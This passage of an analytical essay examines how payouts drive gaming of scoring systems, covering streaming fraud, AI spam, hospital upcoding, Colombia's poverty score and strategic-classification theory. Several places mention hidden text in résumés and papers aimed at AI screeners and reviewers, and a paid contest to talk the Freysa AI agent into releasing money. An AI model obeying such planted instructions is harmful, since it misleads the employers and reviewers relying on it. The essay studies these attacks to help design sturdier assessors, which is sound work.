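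A threshold works best against mass submission. If someone uploads 10,000 AI tracks and each gets 100 plays a year by chance, the threshold cuts the payment for those million streams from $4,000 to nothing. It works less well against people who use fake listeners, because they can add plays until each track qualifies, but it limits how thinly they can spread those plays. Smith boasted in early 2024 of 4 billion streams since 2019, or roughly 800 million a year. Spread over 400,000 songs on four services, that would be only 500 plays a year per song on each service, too few to earn anything under Spotify's rule. To qualify with the same number of plays, he would have needed to use half as many songs, which would have made each one easier to notice.

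Honest beginners lose money too, though less than $4 a year per track at this rate. The threshold also gives them a new reason to cheat, because for a track with 900 streams, the next 100 are worth $4 instead of 40 cents.

Spotify also began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming, reportedly €10 a month for each track on which at least 90% of the plays are fake. Like the threshold, this makes it more expensive to spread fake plays across many tracks. A fraudster with 200,000 songs, whose distributor passed on the charge, would owe €20,000 a month if Spotify caught 1% of them. The charge also gives distributors a reason to check their customers. A distributor can see a customer's whole catalogue, while a streaming service may not know that thousands of invented artists share one owner.

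A fine can punish the wrong person, because anyone can send fake plays to a stranger's song, and some musicians pay for what they believe is ordinary promotion. A streaming service can protect innocent musicians by ignoring fake plays without fining anyone, as Google does with most spam links. But then a fraudster whose attempt fails loses only what the accounts cost.

Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. This figure counts the spam it found, but doesn't show whether the threshold or the fines reduced the amount people submitted. Deezer goes further in one respect. Under its July 2026 rules, it will delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months.

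### Real viewers on Facebook and YouTube

YouTube gives creators a share of the advertising income from their videos, and Facebook has paid bonuses based on how many people see and respond to a post. AI-generated videos and posts can raise views and responses without fake accounts, because real people stop to look at them. Rules that target fake listeners therefore do little on these platforms.

Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image reached 40 million views and was among the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters did not seem to realise that the images were AI-generated. Some of the pages belonged to scammers and others sent visitors to sites full of advertisements, so Facebook's own payments were not the only motive.

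In 2024, Koebler found a more direct link to those payments. People in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were making AI images for Facebook's bonus programme and learning how from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. A bonus that would hardly interest an American creator can be a good wage where incomes are lower, so a global payment formula attracts the most effort from those places. This is good evidence that Facebook was paying for mass-produced images, but it doesn't show how many there would have been without the bonus.

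Both companies tightened their rules in July 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, said accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material would lose access to payments for a time and reach fewer people. A freshly generated AI image doesn't copy any particular post, so this rule doesn't cover much of what Koebler described. YouTube changed the name of its rule from "repetitious" to "inauthentic" content and clarified that mass-produced videos can't earn money, though creators may still use AI.

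Later that year Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, looked at 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels and classed 278, or about 2%, as showing only low-quality AI video. It estimated their combined income at $117 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. The estimate is based on audience figures, so it shows that these channels could still find an audience, but not whether YouTube was still paying them under the new rule. In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of such videos by building on YouTube's existing systems against spam and clickbait.

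## How attack volume grows with the payout

Bigger payouts don't always bring more fraud. People fake streams on music services, where a single stream pays about 0.4 cents, yet grant applications are not full of fraud, even though the median UKRI grant is £300,000. The six settings also differ in what an attempt requires, how often it works and what happens to people who get caught.

| Setting | Payout | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Penalty | Who bears the cost of checking | Entries and attacks |
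|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Visitors, worth about 2 cents each to an ad-filled site in 2011 | Cents for a machine-written page | Low on crowded topics, high on topics nobody else covers | Demotion | The search company, and users who open bad results | Much more new content, according to Google; no count of attacks |
| Résumés | A job | Almost nothing with a copied recipe | From almost no gain to near the top of the ranking, depending on the model | Rejection | The employer | More applications; share with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% |
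| Research papers | A publication, which helps with jobs and grants | A line of hidden text | Low, since most reviews are not fully AI-written | Rejection, misconduct report | Volunteer reviewers and organisers | 18 preprints found in 2025, plus "a handful" of ICML papers |
| Grants | £300,000 (UKRI median) | Writing time, which AI reduces | 19% of all applications at UKRI | Up to a permanent ban for proven misconduct | Expert reviewers | 57% more applications at 12 funders; no count of attacks |
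| Bug bounties (curl) | $500 to $10,000 | Minutes with a chatbot | Under 5% of all reports in 2025 | Account ban | Maintainers, at 1.5 to 12 hours a report | More reports in 2025, then about twice as many, and better ones, after payments ended |
| Streaming | About $0.004 a stream | $2.83 to $11 a month per account | High until somebody notices | Withheld royalties, rarely prison | The streaming service; other musicians lose what it misses | AI uploads to Deezer up from 20,000 to 90,000 a day in 18 months |

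The payout from one success doesn't reliably predict how much gaming a setting attracts, because people can try far more often in some settings than in others. Michael Smith collected more than $10 million in streaming royalties, a fraction of a cent at a time, by running up to 10,000 accounts. A site owner can publish thousands of pages, while a researcher has only a few papers to submit each year, each under their own name.

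The six settings differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of money. The end of curl's bounty comes closest to a test, but on the same day curl also changed where people send reports. Better evidence comes from economic theory and from studies of other settings where the payout changed.

### Rivals can spend most of the prize

The simple condition for when gaming pays took the gain from gaming as given, but in a contest the gain depends on what everyone else does. In a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning equals their share of all the money that the rivals spend on competing. Someone who spends *x* to win a prize *V*, while the others spend *Y* between them, expects a profit of *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. They stop spending when another dollar would add only a dollar to their expected winnings. If *n* equal rivals all reason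 this way, the result is

**spending by each rival = V(n − 1)/n²**

**total spending = V(n − 1)/n**

Ten rivals for $100,000 therefore spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 in total. Each has a 10% chance of winning, which is worth $10,000, and so expects a profit of $1,000. Two rivals would together spend half the value of the prize, and a hundred would spend 99% of it.

The model covers any spending that raises the score, including spending on better work. If gaming costs less than better work for the same rise in score, the rivals spend their money on gaming. The assessor then gets nothing from the $90,000, and the rivals don't gain either, because each would have had the same 10% chance if nobody had spent anything.

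Total spending is proportional to the prize, so its *elasticity* (the percentage change for a 1% change in the payout) is exactly 1. The amount of gaming also depends on its price, so halving the price doubles the amount, just as doubling the prize does. If AI makes gaming 20 times cheaper, about as much as it sped up one firm's sales emails, the effect in this model is the same as raising the prize from $100,000 to $2 million. Few employers or funders have raised their payouts nearly that much.

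The number of rivals can change too. Suppose that taking part has a fixed cost *F*, such as the time it takes to register. Each rival expects to make *V*/*n*² before paying it, so newcomers keep joining until that profit has fallen to *F*. Economists call this *free entry*, and it gives

**n = √(V/F)**

| Prize | Fixed cost of taking part | Entrants | Spending by each on competing |
|---|---|---|---|
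| $100,000 | $1,000 | 10 | $9,000 |
| $400,000 | $1,000 | 20 | $19,000 |
| $100,000 | $250 | 20 | $4,750 |
| $100,000 | $10 | 100 | $990 |

When anyone can enter, the entrants together spend as much as the prize is worth. In the first row, they spend $90,000 on competing and $10,000 on entering.

Quadrupling the prize doubles the number of entrants, and so does cutting the fixed cost of entry to a quarter. But the larger prize makes each entrant put about twice as much into competing, while the lower entry cost makes each put in about half as much. Higher stakes should therefore bring more elaborate attempts, like Smith's years of work on hiding fake streams. A lower entry cost should bring mass submission, like the reports that people sent to curl after a few minutes with a chatbot.

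Counting entrants can also mislead about how much effort has changed. In Oyama and colleagues' model of bug bounties, researchers join if the expected payoff covers the cost of taking part. In their main numerical example, stricter rules raise that cost and shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to about 9, although the bounty stays the same. Those who remain search harder because they have fewer competitors, so total effort falls by a smaller proportion than the number of researchers.

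These models assume that everyone is equally able, knows the odds and has no scruples. In practice, weaker rivals may give up when they face a much stronger one, and many people won't cheat at all. The models are therefore more useful for comparing the effects of payouts and costs than for predicting how much gaming there will be.

### When many people share one weakness

The contest formulas predict that attacks will grow smoothly with the payout, but gaming often depends on somebody first finding out what fools the assessor, and many users can share that work.

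Suppose finding a weakness in a screening program costs $100,000 in experiments. Exploiting it then costs each applicant $20 and raises their chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and 1,000 applicants would do so if they expected to profit. At a payout of $11,900, each would gain $99 on average, or $99,000 in total, so the search isn't worth its cost. At $12,100, they would gain $101,000. If someone can sell them the method for nearly all of that gain, a rise of less than 2% in the payout can increase the number of attacks from zero to 1,000.

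Lowering the payout again does not reverse the jump in attacks, because attackers only have to pay once to find the weakness. At $5,000, each user of the attack still gains $30. The attack stays profitable until the payout drops below $2,000, so an assessor who wants to stop it will usually do better to fix the weakness.

The search also becomes worthwhile at a lower payout when more people can use the result. With 10,000 potential users instead of 1,000, the search costs $10 per person, and a payout of $3,000 is enough. An assessor that thousands of employers share can therefore attract such searches even if none of the jobs pays especially well.

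Real jumps are likely to be less sharp. People hear about a trick at different times, and some won't use it. Some who find a weakness publish it for attention or as a warning, and their timing has little to do with the payout. Others keep it to themselves so that the assessor doesn't fix it. The share of hireEZ résumés with hidden content rose in 2024, when the trick was getting more publicity, but it didn't double.

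### Colombia's poverty score

The jump was much clearer in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for a score that decided who got public benefits. In the 1990s the government gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100, based on an interview about housing, utilities, education, income and family members. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff ran the interviews and processed the answers.

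Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave the formula to municipal officials. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over time. They applied the same formula to national household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to fake a low score, and found no such drop.

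In one municipality, 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were apparently interviewed on the same day. All scored 31, with identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. This looks like the work of officials rather than of families who lied separately. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, costing around 7% of the health and social security budget.

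Until 2002 the score was used mainly for health insurance, so a new benefit can't explain the jump in 1998. The formula made it much easier to produce a qualifying score. Before officials had the formula, local politicians took advantage of the fact that many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews before elections.

Manipulation was still greater where the stakes were higher. Politicians could gain votes by getting people onto the programme, and a vote is worth more in a close race. The study measured manipulation by comparing the number of interviews just below and just above the threshold. Where the winning margin at the previous election was about 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) narrower, manipulation in the six months before the next election was about 0.18 standard deviations higher. No such relationship appeared outside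 the campaign period, which makes it more likely that the election was the reason. Manipulation was slightly lower in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, though this evidence is weaker.

### Hospitals that changed their codes

American hospitals provide one of the best tests of how gaming responds to price. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays a fixed amount for each patient based on a diagnosis code. Many diagnoses have two codes, and the higher-paying one used to cover patients who had complications or were at least 70. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices. Payments for the higher-paying codes rose by an average of 11% and those for the lower-paying codes fell by 6%, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011).

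In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) studied a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. The price changes make a good experiment because they were not a response to the hospitals' costs. Hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, a practice known as *upcoding*, and collected an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals upcoded more. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses that had become more profitable.

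The higher payout increased gaming without increasing admissions. A hospital can change a code with some paperwork, but it needs a bed and staff to treat another patient. An assessor who tracked only admissions would have missed the gaming.

Some of the new codes may have been accurate. Before 1988 a hospital gained nothing by recording a 75-year-old's complications, because the stay already qualified for the higher price based on the patient's age. Better record-keeping alone could have increased use of the higher codes, but it would not obviously explain why the increase was larger for diagnoses where the price gap had grown more.

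Later evidence suggests that how hard it is to upcode can matter more than how much it pays. A 2007 reform made the top codes harder to justify. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) found in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* that before the reform, hospitals used high codes more often where the difference in payment between codes was larger, and that this pattern disappeared afterward.

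Upcoding itself continued. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, studied five states from 2011 to 2019. The number of patients in the highest-paying categories grew by 41%, and they estimate that it would have grown by only 13% if hospitals' coding had not changed. An assessor can therefore face a lot of gaming even where small price differences no longer predict it.

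### Cash for papers in *Science*

China introduced cash bonuses for researchers who published in leading journals in 2001, South Korea in 2006 and Turkey in 2008. The South Korean government paid about $3,000 for a paper in a journal such as *Science* or *Nature*, and some Chinese institutes paid half a year's salary or more. *Science* accepted about 7% of submissions between 2000 and 2009, so a $3,000 bonus was worth about $220 per submission on average. For a paper with a 1% chance of acceptance, it was worth $30, which may be enough reason to submit the paper if it is already written.

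*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared submissions to *Science* from 30 countries over ten years. It controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and each country's spending on university research. Cash bonuses were associated with 46% more submissions. Policies that tied a university's funding to publications were associated with 24% more, and policies that tied promotion or salary to publications with 12% more.

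The finding that submissions increased is fairly solid, although the size of the increase depends on the method. When the researchers used a country's total scientific output instead of its research spending and added other controls, the increase for cash bonuses was 28%.

The evidence is less clear on whether the extra papers were worse. The estimated effect of cash bonuses on the number of published papers is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a 46% fall to a 77% rise, so accepted papers might have grown as fast as submissions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) therefore went too far in reporting that the bonuses had no effect on publication success. The acceptance rate was about a third lower with cash bonuses in the main analysis, but the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant in another check.

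Cash may not have caused the rise in submissions either. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen suggested that the bonuses were only one sign of wider pressure to publish, and Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for causation with their data. They also couldn't tell whether more people submitted papers or the same people submitted more. Sending an honest paper to an ambitious journal is also not an attack. The study is best read as moderate evidence that a payout increases entries when an extra attempt takes little effort.

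It does not give an elasticity with respect to the bonus. Going from no bonus to $3,000 is an infinite percentage increase.

### What larger bug bounties bring in

Two studies of bug bounties estimate the elasticity of bug reports with respect to bounty size. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020 and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median. A typical programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its average bounty would bring in roughly half a report more each month.

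This estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no data on how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws pay more and are harder to find, so a programme can have high average payments and few reports even if researchers care a lot about money. The study adjusted for reverse causation in two other variables but not in the bounty.

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for the least sensitive targets unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the change with the 18 months before. The average payment per flaw rose by 177%, and the number of valid flaws reported rose by 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month. This gives an elasticity of about 0.21 (37 divided by 177).

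The response was much larger for the best work. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an elasticity of 1.34. The elasticity for flaws in the most sensitive targets was 7.24, but there were so few of these that the plausible range is 2.2 to 32. A few very productive people joined and existing researchers moved to more valuable targets, but the number of newcomers did not rise noticeably. This fits the idea that higher stakes draw more effort from each participant.

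Even these estimates are uncertain. Wang and colleagues could not establish that the higher rewards caused the increase in the total number of flaws. They also measured what Google paid rather than what it advertised, and payments depend partly on which flaws people find. The average payment rose by 76% even in two Google programmes whose advertised rewards had not changed.

Both studies counted only valid reports, which is their biggest limitation for the study of gaming. Finding twice as many real flaws takes more time and skill, and the software may not contain that many. Somebody who sends invented flaws faces neither limit, so the number of worthless reports could rise far more steeply with the bounty, even if the elasticity for real flaws is low.

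### Why people lie so little in experiments

Laboratory experiments seem to contradict the idea that larger payouts lead to more gaming. In the usual design, a person privately rolls a die, reports the result and gets more money for a higher number. Nobody can check any one report, but researchers can compare the average report with the average expected from a fair die.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies in which people could earn more by lying in what they reported, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if the best report paid $1 and honest reports averaged 50 cents, people would take home about 62 cents on average. Raising the stakes 500-fold made little difference.

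Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments of their own to find out why. They conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. When the share of high-paying outcomes rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get one rose by almost 30 percentage points, probably because a good result had become more believable. People also exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true outcome.

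Despite these results, larger payouts could sharply increase attacks outside the laboratory. The experiments measure average behavior, but a small minority can produce most attacks. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 game a score, and doubling the payout raises this to 20. If each person attacks equally often, attack volume doubles, but the share of honest people falls only from 99% to 98%, which an experiment could easily miss. Volume would grow far more if one of the extra ten ran thousands of accounts.

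A bigger payout can also fund work that cheating in a laboratory doesn't require. Participants in a die-rolling experiment already know how to lie about the roll, and lying takes no effort. Outside the laboratory, money can pay for finding a weakness, producing 200,000 songs or hiring a consultant. It can also attract people from elsewhere, as Facebook's bonuses did, whereas participants in an experiment sign up before they see how easy it is to cheat.

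Gaming is also often more ambiguous than lying about a die roll. A hospital employee who picks the higher-paying of two plausible billing codes may not think of it as lying, and the money goes to the hospital, not the employee. The desire to look honest does little to restrain people when an exaggerated claim looks ordinary.

The experiments are still a good reason to doubt models that assume everyone will game a system as soon as doing so benefits them. They also help explain why only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text.

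### Paying to persuade Freysa

In November 2024, players of an online game paid for each message they sent to Freysa, an AI agent instructed never to release the money it controlled. Anyone who got it to release the money would win the whole pot. Bitcoinist reported that the fee started at about $10 and rose exponentially, with a cap of $4,500. The game added 70% of each fee to the prize.

The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that 195 players had made 482 attempts by the time somebody won. The prize had reached $47,316, and the last message cost $449. Players paid about $56,000 in total if the fee rose by the same percentage each time, or about $68,000 if fees supplied the entire prize. Both estimates exceed the value of the prize.

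Rational players in a Tullock contest would not do this, because they would lose money on average. Some players may have overestimated their chances, and others probably paid for fun. At the final fee, a player needed at least a 0.95% chance of winning to break even, but only one of the 482 attempts, or 0.2%, succeeded.

The game shows that people will pay hundreds of dollars for one attempt to attack an AI if the prize is large enough. It can't show how the number of attempts changes with the prize, because the fee rose along with the prize. The players were also cryptocurrency enthusiasts in a game that invited them to attack, so the restraint that Abeler and colleagues found would have had little effect.

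### Why no single elasticity exists

The evidence best fits a curve with a jump in it. Few people game a score when no method is known or the known methods are too hard to use. Once an easy method spreads, gaming can rise suddenly, as it did in Colombia. After that, gaming grows moderately as the payout rises, as it did in hospitals, until most people willing to game the score already do. Detection can limit this growth, and so can crowding, because injected text helps each applicant less as more applicants use it.

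This curve combines results from very different settings, and nobody has measured the whole curve in a single setting. None of these studies varied the payout and counted attacks on an AI assessor, so the curve's shape for résumé screeners or AI reviewers is an informed guess.

The size of the payout matters least when an attempt costs almost nothing. If a machine-written entry costs one cent and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $10,000, it returns $1 on average. Halving the payout reduces that to 50 cents, still fifty times the cost. Sending the entry would stay profitable until the assessor cut the payout by 99%, to $100. Raising the cost of an attempt to just over a dollar would also make it unprofitable, without reducing the prize for everyone else.

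The payout matters more when an attack requires a large investment. Nobody runs 10,000 streaming accounts or spends $100,000 studying a screening program for a small return. Halving the payout might prevent such an investment, provided nobody has already made it.

The elasticity therefore depends on where a setting is on the curve. It is zero if nobody has a workable method or if everyone willing to game already does, and it can be very large at the jump. It also depends on what people count. In Google's programme alone, the estimates ranged from 0.21 for all valid flaws to 7.24 for one small group of them. The method of calculation also matters when the change is large. Using logarithms instead of simple percentages would raise Google's overall figure from 0.21 to 0.31.

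If an assessor guards larger payouts more carefully, as search engines seem to do for valuable queries, counting only successful attacks will underestimate the elasticity of attack volume with respect to payout. The estimate could even be negative.

Measuring how hard a particular assessor's score is to game may be more useful, as researchers did in a field experiment in Kenya described in the next section. Bounty platforms could also estimate how the number of worthless reports changes with the payout, because they already process and reject those reports. Sridhar and Ng noted that public programmes on HackerOne receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private ones, but left invalid reports out of their analysis.

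## Scoring and selection rules that leave less to gain

An assessor who can't predict how much gaming a payout will attract can still choose a rule that leaves less to gain from gaming. A rule is *stable* here if, after people have responded to it, it still selects on quality and the assessor can keep running it. Colombia's poverty score failed the first condition once officials had the formula. curl's bounty failed the second because checking reports took more time than the team had. The way a score turns into a payout mostly affects the first condition, while fees and caps on entries, which the next section covers, mostly help with the second.

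### Moving the pass mark

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a game with two moves. The assessor publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then decides whether to spend money or effort changing what the assessor sees. The change doesn't affect whether they are qualified. In one example, a school considers the number of books in a pupil's home because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find out can buy books and store them unread in the attic.

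An example adapted from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows which applicants pay to raise their scores. Suppose there is one applicant at each true test score, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth $3,000, and each extra point costs $1,000 in coaching that teaches nothing useful. Applicants will therefore buy one or two points if that gets them accepted, but not three, which would cost as much as acceptance is worth.

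| Pass mark | Who buys points | Mistakes | What qualified applicants must pay to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 and 49 | 48 and 49 get in | $0 |
| 51 | 49 and 50 | 49 gets in | $1,000 |
| 52 | 50 and 51 | None | $3,000 |
| 53 | 51 and 52 | 50 stays out | $6,000 |

A pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but the only people still buying points are qualified. Together they pay $3,000 for places they would have got for nothing if nobody gamed the score. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the average cost qualified people would have to pay to pass. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, an assessor who becomes more accurate by raising the pass mark always increases this burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden, which in a case like this one will often mean a pass mark between 50 and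 52.

The burden can grow much faster than the payout. If the value of acceptance doubles from $3,000 to $6,000, people will buy up to five points. The pass mark then has to be 55 to keep out the unqualified, and the qualified must pay a total of $15,000, five times as much as before.

The pass mark of 52 also sorts applicants perfectly only if everyone pays the same price per point. Suppose some applicants can buy points for $500 each, and acceptance is still worth $3,000. At a pass mark of 52, unqualified applicants in this group with true scores of 47, 48 and 49 get in. Raising the mark to 55 keeps them out, but it also shuts out qualified applicants at 50, 51 and 52 who pay the full price. No single pass mark sorts both groups correctly. Milli and colleagues find that a disadvantaged group can bear more of the burden, and that the gap widens as the assessor becomes more accurate.

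Finding the best pass mark for one score is easy. Hardt and colleagues proved that when a rule uses many features and the difficulty of changing them is arbitrary, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a rule that small changes can't improve is hard to find. An assessor therefore has to make some assumption about how difficult gaming is, but a rough one can be enough. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of this difficulty were off and there was only a little gaming.

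### Giving gameable evidence less weight

Many payouts rise gradually with a score instead of jumping at a pass mark. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this case. The assessor chooses a *weight*, which is how much the payout rises for each extra point of score, and wants each person's payout to match their quality. People respond to the weight:

**score = quality + stakes × weight × gaming ability**

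Some people can raise their scores by gaming much more than others can, so the assessor can't tell whether a high score reflects quality or gaming. If everyone were equally good at gaming, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the assessor could subtract it. Higher stakes make scores less informative because they increase the part that comes from gaming but not the part that comes from quality.

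Suppose that the stakes equal 1, and that quality and gaming ability vary equally (each with a standard deviation of 1) and are unrelated. At a weight of *b*, quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + *b*²) of the variation in scores. If the assessor also corrects for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error in the payouts is

**(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴**

The first term is the error from responding too little to quality, and the second is the error from paying for gaming.

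| Weight | How the assessor arrives at it | Share of score variation due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses data from before anyone gamed | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates until the weight settles | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Allows for gaming in advance | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 100% | 1.00 |

An assessor who relies on the original data does no better than one who ignores the score and pays everyone the same. Re-estimating the score's weight from each new batch helps. In this example, the best weight for a batch equals the share of the variation in its scores that comes from quality, which is 0.50 for the first gamed batch. People game less at that weight, so the best weight for the next batch is 0.80. It then falls to 0.61, and the swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.68.

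A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores people currently produce, so lowering it slightly loses very little information. But lowering it also reduces gaming immediately, which makes the scores more accurate. The first small cut is therefore a net gain, and further cuts help until the weight reaches 0.59.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain because the scores are then accurate enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and an assessor who raises the weight will bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik's advice therefore applies only to an assessor who can commit to giving the evidence less weight than its current accuracy suggests. A bank with many competitors would lose business by ignoring useful information about borrowers, so in such markets a regulator might have to impose the lower weight.

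In this example, most of the benefit comes from noticing the gaming at all. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.68 cuts the error by about two-thirds, and lowering it further to 0.59 cuts the remaining error by 9%. Doubling the stakes lowers the best weight to 0.42, and even at that weight the error rises from 0.29 to 0.46.

Putting less weight on one kind of evidence requires putting more weight on something else or reducing the differences in what people get. If a funder ranks proposals by a single score and funds the top ten, halving every score doesn't change which proposals get funded. The funder could instead add evidence that is harder to game, such as an interview, or leave part of the decision to chance.

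The case for a lower weight is weaker when gaming reveals something useful. Someone who studies hard for an admissions test may also study hard at university, and Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse if the assessor cares enough about that ability. Gaming can also reveal low quality. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers. When the chance of detection is moderate, only authors with weak papers take the risk, so a detected instruction is evidence that the paper is weak. This requires strong authors to have more to lose, as they usually do.

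### Paying people to game an algorithm in Kenya

These results assume that the assessor knows how hard gaming is. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide whom to lend to.

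In some weeks, people's pay didn't depend on their phone use, so the app recorded their ordinary behaviour. In other weeks, it paid a randomly chosen rate for one activity, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The responses showed how hard each activity was to change. The estimates imply that, at one cent per action, a typical person would send about 29 extra texts a week, make two extra calls, or receive one extra call. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, and this kind of difference matters in Frankel and Kartik's model.

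In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner. Some people faced a standard rule based on whatever had best predicted income in the ordinary weeks. Others faced a *robust rule* that took into account the measured difficulty of gaming. The team also varied whether people saw the formula and a calculator for working out their pay.

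Of the two rules for income, the robust one gives less weight to behavior that is easy to fake. The standard rule added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by only 13%, because calls are fairly hard to fake, but cut the weight on sent texts by 73%. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

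The table gives the typical gap, in dollars, between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The small advantage under secrecy could be due to chance, as could the robust rule's advantage for income alone. Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead led to an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule.

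All of these errors are large because phone use was a poor predictor of the characteristics being scored, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment is good evidence that allowing for gaming improves a scoring rule, but a rule based on weak predictors will still be inaccurate.

The conditions were also mild, since the most anyone could earn was about $10 a week and there was little time for a market in recipes to develop. The measured costs describe ordinary people changing their own habits. They would greatly overstate the costs for somebody with software that sends texts automatically, so an assessor would have to repeat the measurements whenever a new tool made gaming cheaper.

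Measuring how hard activities are to manipulate doesn't always require an experiment this large. The team asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different activities. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, rules based on these predictions did much better than the standard rule at identifying high earners and very slightly worse at predicting scores on an intelligence test. An employer using an AI screener could pay a few dozen people to raise the scores of a fixed set of résumés without adding any true information, then reduce the weight on the features they found easiest to inflate.

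Many companies instead retrain their rules whenever performance slips. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the rule was still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds of retraining. The rule relies on an easily gamed behaviour, so people game it. In the new data, the behaviour predicts nothing, so the next rule ignores it. People then stop gaming it, and it looks informative again. The researchers chose this case to show how badly retraining can fail. With the gaming costs measured in Kenya, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse again.

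### Adding randomness to the decision

A pass mark is tempting to game because one point can decide whether an applicant gets paid. Braverman and Garg study rules that accept people with a probability that rises gradually with their score. In the earlier example, suppose an applicant with a score of 48 has no chance, 49 has a one-third chance, 50 has two-thirds, and anyone with 51 or more gets in. Each extra point then raises the expected payout by at most a third of $3,000. That is $1,000, the same as a point costs, so nobody gains by buying one.

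This rule makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, because an applicant with a score of 49 sometimes gets in and one with a score of 50 sometimes doesn't. The pass mark of 52 made no mistakes but cost qualified applicants $3,000. If a mistake is as bad as losing $3,000, the random rule's total cost is $2,000, so it is better. Braverman and Garg prove that for a broad class of costs, the most efficient rule of this kind leaves nobody with a reason to game.

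As with a low weight, the assessor has an incentive to break the random rule. Once nobody games their score, every score is genuine, and the assessor would do better to accept everyone at 50 or above. If applicants expect that, they will start gaming their scores again. The law may also require equal treatment for applicants with identical scores. When someone applies to many colleges or employers that each use a random rule, their overall chance of success depends on all of them, so the assessors would have to coordinate.

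Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurement itself noisy, for example by limiting what information the assessor can see. An assessor can't go back on that as easily. Noise can only make decisions worse if nobody games the score, but it sometimes improves them when people do, because gaining a point by gaming no longer guarantees a pass. In some of their examples, it also makes errors more equal between groups that find gaming easier and groups that find it harder. These examples use a single score, so they show that noise can help but not how often.

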